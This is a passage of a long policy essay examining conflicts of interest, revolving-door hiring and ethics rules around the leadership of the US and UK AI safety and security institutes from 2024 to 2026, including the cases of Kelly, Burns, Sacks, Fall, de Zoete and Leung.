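Christiano told TIME by email that he had resigned from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before taking the government job. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, quotes a company statement that he left in April 2024, the month of his appointment. He had little time to use the trust's powers. In May, the trust could elect only one of Anthropic's five directors, and the company announced the trust's first choice at the end of that month.

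Matheny had left the trust in December 2023 to pre-empt conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, according to the same company statement. The House committee's letter came the same month, but nothing shows that it prompted him to leave. So in November, when NIST was reportedly planning to fund RAND, RAND's chief executive was still a trustee at a company whose models the institute would test. This was a more definite conflict than RAND's links with effective altruism, because the trust seats carried formal duties towards one company and a shared philosophy does not oblige anyone to protect Anthropic. Yet Politico's report discussed the movement at length and did not mention the trust.

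Christiano's resignation ended his formal role at Anthropic, but he still had friends there and a history with OpenAI. Recusal is the usual safeguard for such ties, but the Commerce Department's announcement did not mention recusal from work involving OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC or METR. It also left the trust out of his biography and did not say whether he still owned any OpenAI equity. If he did, section 208 would generally have barred him from taking part in tests of OpenAI's models without a waiver.

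Christiano may well have agreed recusals privately with the department's ethics officials, but the announcement gave the public less information about him than Britain's register eventually gave about Hogarth. The suspicion that he would favour former colleagues was therefore reasonable, and the department could have reduced it with a few sentences in the press release. It remained a suspicion, because none of the 2024 reports gave an example of a test he had softened or exaggerated.

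### What Kelly built

On 29 August 2024, less than seven months after Raimondo named Kelly director, the institute announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described them as the first of their kind between the US government and industry. Each company signed a separate memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to its major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to research ways to measure and reduce risks with the companies, and to suggest safety improvements to them together with its British counterpart.

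Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. Kelly had no power to demand access, so getting two of the leading developers to sign was an achievement. But the agreements built on voluntary commitments that AI companies had already made to the Biden White House. Her years in that White House may have helped her more here than technical knowledge would have.

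Kelly also chaired the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten members, including the European Union, founded in November 2024. The network depended on her too much. After she left, the United States kept the chair but left it vacant. In July 2025 the members elected Ollie Ilott, by then director of the British institute, to succeed her, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*.

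Kelly left on 5 February 2025, 16 days after Donald Trump took office. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, and Reuters reported, in an article carried by Insurance Journal, that his plans for the institute were unclear. His administration renamed it that June. Kelly had helped write the revoked order, so she had an obvious reason to leave whether or not another employer wanted her.

### Her move to Anthropic

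Kelly (2025) wrote *At Anthropic, we believe that AI can increase nonprofit capacity* for Fortune in December 2025 as the company's head of beneficial deployments. The article does not give her start date. The Daily Beast's *Biden staffers find powerful new home to keep up fight against Trump* puts it in March, which from the context means March 2025, about a month after she left the institute. The Daily Beast piece is mocking and calls Anthropic the Democrats' "own AI company", so the date deserves some caution.

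Kelly wrote that Anthropic's mission had attracted her. Her team had worked with almost 100 organisations on a programme to help non-profits use Claude, the company's AI model. The Epilepsy Foundation, for example, was using Claude to offer round-the-clock support to people with epilepsy. Anthropic's *Beneficial Deployments* lists the team's other areas as global health, life sciences, economic mobility and education. The work suits her background, which includes an Oxford degree in social policy and a senior job at a financial technology start-up. It is also quite different from negotiating with her former institute about model tests.

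The public evidence does not suggest that the prospect of this job led her to favour Anthropic as director. She had the opportunity, since the institute negotiated with Anthropic and then prepared to test its models under her leadership. But the institute announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day and described them in the same terms, so the two companies appear to have received the same treatment. About six months then passed before she reportedly started her new job, and in that time an election removed the administration she worked for. The case against her relies only on the order of events. Evidence of bias would be something like a delayed warning about an Anthropic model, or a concession that the institute had refused to OpenAI.

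Kelly does not say in her article when she and Anthropic first discussed a job. The date matters because, if they were negotiating before 5 February, section 208 required her to stand aside from matters affecting the company's finances while she was still director.

The move also had a political side. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes corporate influence on government, has counted 98 former senior Biden officials who went to companies in the AI industry. It puts 14 of them at Anthropic, the second most common destination. These numbers do not show that any of the 98 did a company a favour, and many officials always need new jobs when the president changes. But Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic's hiring of several former Biden staff had annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI. A testing institute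 has to survive changes of government, so it is a problem if the new administration thinks the institute's first director went to work for the opposition's favourite company.

### What section 207 allowed her to do

American law allowed Kelly to join Anthropic the day after she left. Section 207 of title 18 of the United States Code, the main law on jobs after government, restricts what former officials may do for a new employer but does not ban the employment itself. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, a teaching text, describes federal ethics law as aiming to "regulate what it cannot prohibit". The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012) summarises the restrictions, which mostly concern "representational" work, meaning contact with the government on someone else's behalf.

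One of them bars a former official for life from representing a private party to the government on a particular matter that involved identified parties and on which the official worked "personally and substantially". The 2024 agreement with Anthropic seems to qualify, because it was a specific arrangement with a named company and Kelly oversaw the work that led to it. If so, she can never contact the government for Anthropic to influence a decision about that agreement. The ban would not cover a policy that applies to every developer, because such a policy does not involve identified parties. A new agreement with Anthropic is harder to classify, and lawyers could argue over whether it was the same matter.

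A two-year ban covers more of the institute's work, because it applies to specific matters pending under the official's responsibility during the last year in government, including those the official took no part in. Kelly's duties included "executive leadership, management, and oversight" of the institute, according to NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly*. The ban therefore probably covers any test of a particular company's model that was under way in her final year, and it runs until February 2027.

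Senior officials also face a one-year cooling-off period, during which they may not contact their former department on someone else's behalf with "the intent to influence" it (statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC 207*). This ban is broader because it applies even to subjects the official never worked on. It generally covers people whose basic pay is at least 86.5 per cent of a level on the government's executive pay scale, according to an ethics page from the NIH, the government's medical research agency. It is unclear whether Kelly earned enough for the ban to apply. If it did apply, it ended in February 2026. The ban may also cover only part of a department, because ethics officials can treat some agencies as separate, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2008).

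Suppose that in the summer of 2025 Anthropic had wanted the institute to shorten a test that had begun under Kelly. She could not have called her former deputy to ask, but section 207 would not have stopped her from telling the colleague who made the call which staff were flexible, what they worried about and how long the test needed to take. She could also have helped Anthropic prepare for future tests. Other laws protect trade secrets, such as details of an OpenAI model that the institute had seen, but a former official may use her general understanding of how the government works. There is no sign that Kelly has done any of this. The law leaves that choice to her and Anthropic, and Britain would face the same difficulty when Matt Clifford, who had advised its prime minister on AI, joined the company.

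A departing official can ask ethics lawyers where these limits fall, but the public may never see the answer. The Office of Government Ethics publishes some of its advice without names. In one case, it told a department that a former senior employee could not represent a corporation there for a year on any matter pending before the department or in which the department had an interest. Kelly may have received similar advice from the Commerce Department. Her Fortune article does not mention any, and if the government published it without her name, readers would not know it was about her.

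## A researcher removed after four days: Collin Burns and the US centre in 2026

Fourteen months after Elizabeth Kelly left the American centre, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct it. Burns came from Anthropic, which Kelly had joined, and had also done research at OpenAI, so he had the technical background that Kelly lacked. He lost the job within days, in April 2026, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. A year earlier, the White House had let the investor David Sacks direct its AI policy while he and his firm kept hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI.

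### Four days in April

The two main accounts, from the Washington Post and the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, disagree about whether Burns ever held the job. The Post reported that he started work on Monday 20 April and that the White House forced him out on Thursday 23 April. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the Post's explanation was that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

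That Thursday, Mitchell (2026) reported in the Daily Signal article *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still in the "onboarding process" when the department picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. By this account, the department changed its mind about a candidate rather than firing a director.

The accounts may conflict less than they appear to. A new employee can spend the first week on paperwork and briefings, so Burns could have started on Monday and still been onboarding on Thursday. Mitchell's article ends with a note that an earlier version had said Burns "would leave CAISI", which implies he had joined. Later descriptions agree with the Post. The Associated Press wrote that the director was "hired and then fired within days", and Congressman Ro Khanna wrote in a letter that he was ousted four days into his tenure. But Khanna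 cited the Post, so his letter is not independent evidence.

A Commerce Department spokesman told the Daily Signal on the record that Fall "has been selected to serve as the next Director" and would bring "scientific leadership". An official whom Mitchell did not name thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. About a week later NIST, the centre's parent agency, confirmed Fall's role to MeriTalk, and the department repeated its praise of him. None of these statements includes a reason for dropping Burns.

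The claim that Burns was removed because of Anthropic therefore depends on the Post's sources. It is plausible, because his LinkedIn profile listed him at Anthropic from December 2024 and no report mentions any other objection to him. Commerce officials presumably knew his last employer when they chose him, so the White House may not have checked until he arrived. Fall was easy to substitute at short notice because he was already in the department as a senior adviser to the deputy secretary, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

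### The administration's dispute with Anthropic

Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating over how the military could use the company's models in classified work. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Anthropic would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Lawsuits followed. At one point the White House considered an executive order aimed at the company, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

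The two sides had already fallen out. Valerie Wirtschafter said on a podcast from the Brookings think tank that Sacks had for months accused Anthropic of being "woke" and of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. The company had opposed federal efforts to block state AI laws, and its chief executive had stayed away from Trump's inauguration. Wirtschafter thought the White House saw Anthropic as close to the Biden administration. The company employed former Biden officials, including Kelly, which probably reinforced that view.

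The White House reportedly would not accept a former Anthropic researcher as head of the testing centre, but the government had not stopped dealing with the company. In the week Burns lost his job, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given to only about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities.

### What selling shares can cure

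Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, has claimed that Burns gave up Anthropic shares to take the job. That is plausible, because American law would otherwise have kept him out of much of the centre's work on the company. But the public has little evidence to check the claim against. The centre's technical staff report their finances on a confidential form, according to CAISI's job notice *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*. A director may have to file a public form instead, but Burns probably left before one was due.

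"Gave up" is also ambiguous. Burns may have sold shares he already owned, or he may have forfeited shares he would have received only by staying at Anthropic. Many technology employees forfeit shares this way when they resign. Either could have cost him a great deal, given what Anthropic was worth by November.

If Burns no longer held any shares, he had removed the financial conflict, as Ian Hogarth did in Britain. But he had worked at Anthropic until very recently, and selling shares does not remove loyalty to former colleagues.

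Recusal can help, at least for a while. Federal ethics rules generally bar employees from matters involving a company they worked for in the past year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless their agency authorises them to take part. Burns could have left decisions about Anthropic's models to a deputy at first and taken up that work later. This would have been awkward, because Anthropic is one of the developers that matter most to the centre, but he could have done the rest of the job.

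No report mentions an attempt to arrange this. The objection also seems to have concerned only Anthropic. Burns had worked for OpenAI too, and nobody is known to have complained about that. OpenAI was the older tie, so it mattered less, but an official worried about favours to former colleagues would at least have asked about it. The White House's reported objection looks more like one to Anthropic itself, which Burns could not have resolved by selling his shares and recusing himself.

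This could make recruitment harder. A researcher thinking of leaving an AI company for the centre now has to consider that they might give up valuable shares and then lose the new job within a week because their former employer has quarrelled with the president.

### The waivers for David Sacks

Sacks became Trump's AI and crypto czar as an unpaid "special government employee" and kept working at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. In March 2025 the White House gave him two ethics waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI.

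David Warrington, the White House counsel, wrote the crypto waiver on 5 March. The Lever, an investigative news site, quoted its main provision, which waives any conflict in "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". In ethics law, a matter of general applicability is one that affects a whole class of companies, such as a rule for all crypto exchanges, but not a contract with one exchange. The waiver therefore let Sacks work on policy that might raise the value of his remaining holdings along with everyone else's. The quoted words did not let him decide a case about one company he had invested in.

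Weiss (2025) reported in Fortune that Sacks and Craft had already disposed of more than $200 million in crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million was his own. The New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) summarised the reasoning in both waivers: Sacks had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets, and the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his government work. Section 208 requires that last finding for an individual waiver.

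Sacks sold AI holdings that included Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. But he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to public documents described by Michigan Public (2025). This does not prove the waiver wrong, because many of the investments may be small, some belong to Craft and not to Sacks personally, and by 2025 a great many technology companies had some tie to AI. An outsider would need to know what the investments were worth compared with the rest of his wealth to judge whether the total was substantial.

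Sacks's financial disclosure form was not available, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, so nobody outside the government could verify the crypto waiver's claims. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and said they lacked rigorous, objective analysis. A month before the crypto waiver, Trump had fired the head of the Office of Government Ethics, which made it harder to trust the White House's judgement of its own adviser.

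Sacks's status as a special government employee raised another problem. Such employees may work no more than 130 days in any 365, and in return they get looser ethics rules. For example, a private company may pay them for time they spend working for the government. In September 2025 Senator Warren's office (2025) announced that she and seven other members of Congress were investigating whether Sacks had passed the limit. If he had, he was benefiting from rules meant for temporary advisers while doing a permanent official's job.

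He stepped down as AI czar in 2026. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Trump has asked the council for a report on the risks of AI.

### Did the White House apply one standard?

There are respectable reasons to treat the two men differently. Sacks advised on policy for whole industries, while Burns would have overseen tests of individual companies' models, where a recent job at one of those companies matters more. The government was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, and most organisations would hesitate to give a sensitive post to someone who had just left the opposing side.

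But those reasons support limits on what Burns could do, such as a year's recusal from Anthropic's models. The White House had worked out limits for Sacks. It reviewed his holdings, accepted partial sales and explained in writing why it thought the rest were harmless. It published no finding that Burns had any conflict, and if Ball is right, he had no Anthropic shares left.

Political trust explains the decisions on Sacks and Burns better than concern about money or old loyalties does. Sacks had the president's confidence, and a researcher from Anthropic did not. A rule about money would have affected Sacks more than Burns, and a rule about old loyalties should have raised concerns about both, since Sacks and his firm had backed the founders of hundreds of companies that his policies might affect. This inference rests on only two cases, more than a year apart, and different officials may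 have decided them. The administration could weaken it by explaining what Burns had done wrong.

### Chris Fall and the halt in publications

Fall had neither problem, as far as the public record shows. He had been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research, director of the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, and a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Reports of his appointment mention no job at an AI developer. He had run large scientific programmes but had less direct experience than Burns of building frontier models.

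On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order also directed the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring the models' hacking abilities. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, the instruction followed growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

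The centre has a good reason for secrecy, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. But it could withhold the dangerous details and still publish its overall findings, as Britain's institute does with some of its work. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials also believed the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

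The same month, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposed export controls on Anthropic that led the company to take its Fable and Mythos models offline, as Axios reported in *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the problem. A US official later said that the centre and the NSA had found the changes inadequate and prompted further fixes, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The models came back online on 1 July.

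Anthropic gave a different account. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP: Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, quoted the company as saying that the centre's researchers had tested "both our prior and new safeguards" and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is hard to see why the centre would have demanded new ones. Without a published evaluation, we can't tell which account is right, since the official had a reason to make the government look tough and Anthropic had a reason to make its product look safe.

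This episode is also the best argument for removing Burns. If he had still been director in June, he would have had to either judge the safeguards of a company he had left only months earlier or recuse himself from one of the centre's most important decisions of the year.

Republicans as well as Democrats objected to the halt. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he praised the centre for publicly comparing Chinese and American models and exposing security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

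Despite the halt, the centre could still publish at least one unfavourable finding, about a foreign model that the administration had no reason to protect. In July the centre and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

### Three months, then an acting director

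Fall resigned on 20 July. The Commerce Department told Axios that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also serve as the centre's acting head (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*). Raman had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to NIST (2026), and had run NIST for less than three weeks.

A Commerce official said that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. If Raman had, the search began before Fall resigned, which supports the claim that the job was temporary. However, the department did not call it temporary in April, when it announced Fall as "the next Director". The department gave no reason for his resignation, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. The same article also reported that the White House had not named the centre among the agencies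 developing Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. A director might well leave a centre that was losing its role, but Fall has not publicly said that was why he left.

Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. His letter cited public reports that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked the department to justify both departures, the block on publishing evaluations and the removal of documents about its testing agreements with companies. He asked for answers by 1 September.

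Khanna also wrote that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing its evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Trump's own AI Action Plan had told the centre to run these tests and publish the results "as appropriate", so Khanna could criticise the halt without defending a Biden policy.

### Reporting to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a report by The Information that CNA summarised in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. That puts the invitation in about April, the month Burns joined and was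 removed.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) about the informal reporting to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

The White House may have been fixing a practical problem. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to the president's decisions on AI. Burns's removal is an example of poor coordination, since Commerce chose a director whom the White House reportedly would not accept. The June order, which seemed to duplicate the centre's work, is another. Some observers also think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

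Critics think the president's staff could control the findings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He thought this pushed aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Cairncross, who was to be one of the officials' new bosses, had helped order the halt in publications. He was a longtime Republican National Committee official, and senators questioned his lack of cyber experience before confirming him.

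The critics have the better case while the centre publishes so little. If the White House informally asked it to soften a conclusion, the public might have no record of the request and would have no earlier published version to compare with the final one. Nobody has shown that the centre has altered a finding, though, and many government scientists work close to political leaders without changing their results.

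Cairncross's departure became public on 19 November, and a person familiar with the decision said Trump had supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for the job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over as acting cyber director, as MeriTalk reported in *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. He also leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies. If the October plan still applies, some of the centre's senior staff now report partly to Clayton.

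When Fall resigned in July, the Commerce Department expected to announce a new director in the "coming weeks". Four months later it does not appear to have named one.

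## A former political adviser as director, and a technology chief advising the prime minister

The American centre was still waiting for a permanent director when Henry de Zoete took over UK AISI in August 2026, after a career in Conservative politics, consumer start-ups and Downing Street. Jade Leung had by then spent a year as both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Both could get a minister's attention more easily than most scientists can. But ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain, and an official close to ministers may find it harder to tell them something that would upset those companies.

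### From Vote Leave to the institute

De Zoete first worked in government as a special adviser, a political appointee exempt from the civil service's impartiality rule. He worked for Michael Gove, the Conservative education secretary, from 2010 to 2013, and was later digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. In both jobs he worked closely with Dominic Cummings, who later became Boris Johnson's chief adviser, as Trendall (2026) reported in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*.

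He also ran businesses, including Look After My Bills, which he co-founded in 2018 to move households automatically to cheaper energy deals. The company raised £120,000 for a 3 per cent stake on the BBC's Dragons' Den, where entrepreneurs pitch to investors. The owner of GoCompare, a price comparison site, bought the company in 2019. De Zoete then sat on the Cabinet Office's board and advised Rishi Sunak on AI in 2023 and 2024. According to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, he led the strategy that included setting up UK AISI, so he now runs a body he helped to create.

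His two predecessors came from inside government. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, was a career official. When Ilott was promoted in 2025, Adam Beaumont replaced him as interim director. Beaumont came from GCHQ, and his LinkedIn page listed government roles since 2007, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. The published accounts of their careers mention no start-ups or investments. An intelligence official can still have divided loyalties, because his agency may want to exploit a software flaw that the institute wants to fix. Beaumont has since returned to GCHQ, though he could not have made money from a test result by going back.

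In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the institute's staff were scientists and "are not politicians – nor should they be" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). De Zoete is not a scientist, but by June 2026 the institute had divided its leadership between two equal jobs. It advertised for a director to lead on policy, national security and operations, and for a technical co-leader, whose job it described in *Chief Research Officer*. The director needed a strong understanding of AI or the ability to acquire one quickly, and a record of giving ministers or other top officials clear advice on technical subjects. De Zoete's career suits that job better than it would have suited leading a research laboratory alone.

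### How the civil service hires

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the civil service to recruit on merit after "fair and open competition". In practice, a department advertises a job, anyone eligible can apply, and a panel picks the strongest candidate. This makes it harder for ministers to give jobs to friends and supporters.

The act also allows exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them, such as temporary appointments without a full competition. For jobs at Pay Band 2 and above, the upper levels of the senior civil service, a department first needs approval from the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment. The Commission publishes the exceptions it has approved at this level every month, in lists such as *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026). Departments need not report exceptions below that level immediately, as Civil Service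 World explained in *Civil Service Commission launches rapid review of appointments by exception*.

UK AISI approached the Civil Service Commission in 2024 because leading AI specialists expect to go from application to first day in about a week. The Commission granted it "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people without open competition. The institute could fill only agreed kinds of job and had to give candidates technical and behavioural interviews, as the Commission explained in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In one week of April 2025, the department notified the Commission that it had hired a head of testing, a head of alignment and a research engineer for 24 months each. The Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists their names.

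The Commission considers the scheme a success and has extended it to other organisations. It probably helped the institute compete with companies that hire quickly. But recruiters who skip open competition are more likely to rely on people they already know, and in a field this small those people have often worked at the same few companies. The 24-month limit also makes the "tour of duty" part of the contract.

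Appointments by exception caused a political row in 2024. The new Labour government had appointed a donor, Ian Corfield, as a director at the Treasury. He had given the party £20,000 over about a decade. *Appointments row* (Brecknell, 2024) reported that the Commission reviewed departments' use of exceptions and was "largely satisfied". The Commission found considerably fewer exceptions that July and August than in previous years.

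Open competition guards against favouritism in hiring, but it does not remove the private interests of the person hired. The best candidate for director could still own shares in companies the institute tests.

### How de Zoete got his two jobs

In March 2026 DSIT appointed De Zoete as its part-time investment and AI adviser, his first job for this government. Trendall asked the department whether it had advertised the post or considered anyone else, and what De Zoete's hours, salary and grade were. It gave none of these details and replied that the appointment had complied with the recruitment rules. An open competition and a properly made exception would both comply, so we can't tell which it was. Without his grade, outsiders also can't tell whether an exception would have needed the Commission's approval.

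DSIT did advertise the director's job. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, from June 2026, offered £100,000 to £162,500 a year and promised recruitment on merit after fair and open competition. Applicants sent a CV and a statement of up to 750 words. Shortlisted applicants would have a fireside chat, a take-home task and a session with staff before a panel interview. The department asked the successful candidate for a non-binding commitment to stay for three years.

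De Zoete became director about two months later, so he probably won this competition. But neither his official biography nor UKTN's report of his appointment explains how the government chose him. If it appointed him by exception instead, the salary suggests a grade that would have required the Commission to approve the appointment and put his name on a monthly list.

De Zoete would have had an advantage even in a fair contest. Ilott, by then the director general for AI, held an information session for applicants, and the advertisement gave his office's email address as the contact for the vacancy holder. He and de Zoete had both helped set up the institute in 2023 and had been in the same department again since March. Managers often know some of the candidates for a senior job, and having seen someone's work is a good reason to hire them. The government could still reassure outsiders by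 naming the panel.

### Investments in over a hundred start-ups

De Zoete described himself in March as an "angel investor in over a hundred start-ups". Angel investors put their own money into very young companies, often in small amounts. His official biography repeats the number but does not name the companies. It also does not mention which shares he still owns, whether he has sold any since joining the institute, or whether he stays out of any decisions.

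This gap in the public information is not evidence of wrongdoing. Civil servants generally have to tell their department about investments that their work could affect, so de Zoete has probably done so privately. The lack of early public disclosure may not mean much, since Ian Hogarth's register also appeared late. But the announcement of Hogarth's appointment mentioned that he would sell the relevant holdings, and de Zoete's biography contains no similar commitment.

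Most of his investments may have nothing to do with the institute. But even if only one in 20 of the companies works closely with advanced AI models, that is at least five. Some might gain from an alarming report, as Lakera could have when Hogarth owned shares in it. A start-up that builds its product on a particular developer's model may suffer if a bad report delays the next version.

De Zoete could become a shareholder in an AI developer without choosing to. Suppose he put £10,000 into a small software company in 2021, and in 2027 a large AI developer buys it and pays in its own shares. He would then own part of a company whose models his staff at UK AISI test. A declaration he made on his first day would not cover those shares, so he would need to keep it up to date.

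His investments would matter more if the institute took on the new work that Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They want it to help build a British industry of companies that check AI systems, which could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, according to a government estimate they cite. The institute would do this partly by helping to set the requirements for some government work. The director would then influence which start-ups won contracts, and any stake he had in one of them would be a serious conflict of interest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would first have to decide to widen the institute's role.

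Not all of de Zoete's ties are financial. From March to August he was supposed to help attract investment to Britain, then took over the testing of companies that Britain hopes will invest. Sunak, whom he advised in Downing Street, has become a senior adviser to Anthropic. According to the official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, Sunak's personal dealings with the company in office were limited, and there was no suggestion that he had made decisions in expectation of the job. The letter does not cover whether de Zoete would find it awkward to publish a harsh report on his former boss's new employer. But the connection has not obviously helped the institute or the company, since Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute within weeks of his arrival.

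### Which department is responsible now

With DSIT gone, someone other than its permanent secretary must decide which of de Zoete's investments are relevant to the institute's work.

The institute's new sponsor is probably the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. In September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson answered journalists' questions about Anthropic's latest model on the institute's behalf, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The department also announced Leung's new jobs that month. However, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, belongs to both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), carries both departments' names. At the end of November, the institute's website still placed it in DSIT.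 Until the government names the sponsor, the public does not know which permanent secretary is responsible for the director's conflicts of interest.

### Support from both parties

A Labour government has appointed de Zoete twice, which is good evidence that the jobs were not a reward for party loyalty. He had also served on a data and technology group for the government's ten-year health plan. Even his post under Sunak was a civil service position. When de Zoete returned in March, Josh Simons, a Labour MP and until recently a minister, called him "exactly what we need more of" and predicted he would be brilliant.

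This support helps the institute because a director whom both main British parties have employed is more likely to keep his influence after an election, and less likely to lose his job over past associations, as Collin Burns reportedly did. But Simons was only one MP, and he praised de Zoete as an investment adviser, several months before de Zoete became director. Politicians from both parties might also like a director because he is friendly to business, which would not reassure someone worried about his investments.

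His political experience may also help the institute keep its access to American models. The White House reportedly asked developers to withhold that access in September. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it returned after 17 days, although ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan said conversations with the Americans had made him confident about future testing, according to The Indian Express. De Zoete was well placed to help because he had co-led Britain's negotiations at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but none of these accounts describes his role.

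### Jade Leung's two jobs

Before joining Hogarth's taskforce, Leung was head of research and partnerships at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, and then spent just under three years at OpenAI. Capacity reported in *Ex-OpenAI exec named UK Prime Minister's new AI advisor* that she also became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025, succeeding Matt Clifford, who had left in June.

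Jade Leung remained the institute's chief technology officer when she became the prime minister's AI adviser, and divided her time between the institute and Downing Street. She reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). Part of her new job was to help Britain benefit from AI. In a tribute published by the Cabinet Office in September 2026, Narayan thanked her for securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for new data centres.

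Combining the two roles had clear advantages. If the institute's staff found something worrying, the person explaining it to the prime minister understood the tests and knew how certain the result was. A warning can easily lose its caveats or urgency when it passes through several officials who have never tested a model. Leung could also tell the researchers which questions ministers needed them to answer.

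But a prime minister's adviser should help him judge the evidence he receives. When that evidence came from the institute, Leung would have been judging her own team's work. If the team had made a mistake, she might have shared it and confirmed it to the prime minister.

Her work on investment created another risk. Suppose the institute discovers that a new model can help people break into hospital networks, while its developer is deciding whether to build a data centre in a Growth Zone. The chief technology officer should want a blunt report, but the prime minister's adviser knows that one might lead the developer to build elsewhere. Two people in these jobs can argue about it and let a minister decide, whereas one person holding both may decide alone, and the minister may never learn that there was a choice.

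The government wants money from the companies it tests. In the October 2026 Budget, it announced a biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic and £100 million from the government, according to Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*. Leung was no longer the prime minister's adviser by then, and the article doesn't connect her with the deal, but her successor will face the same pressure.

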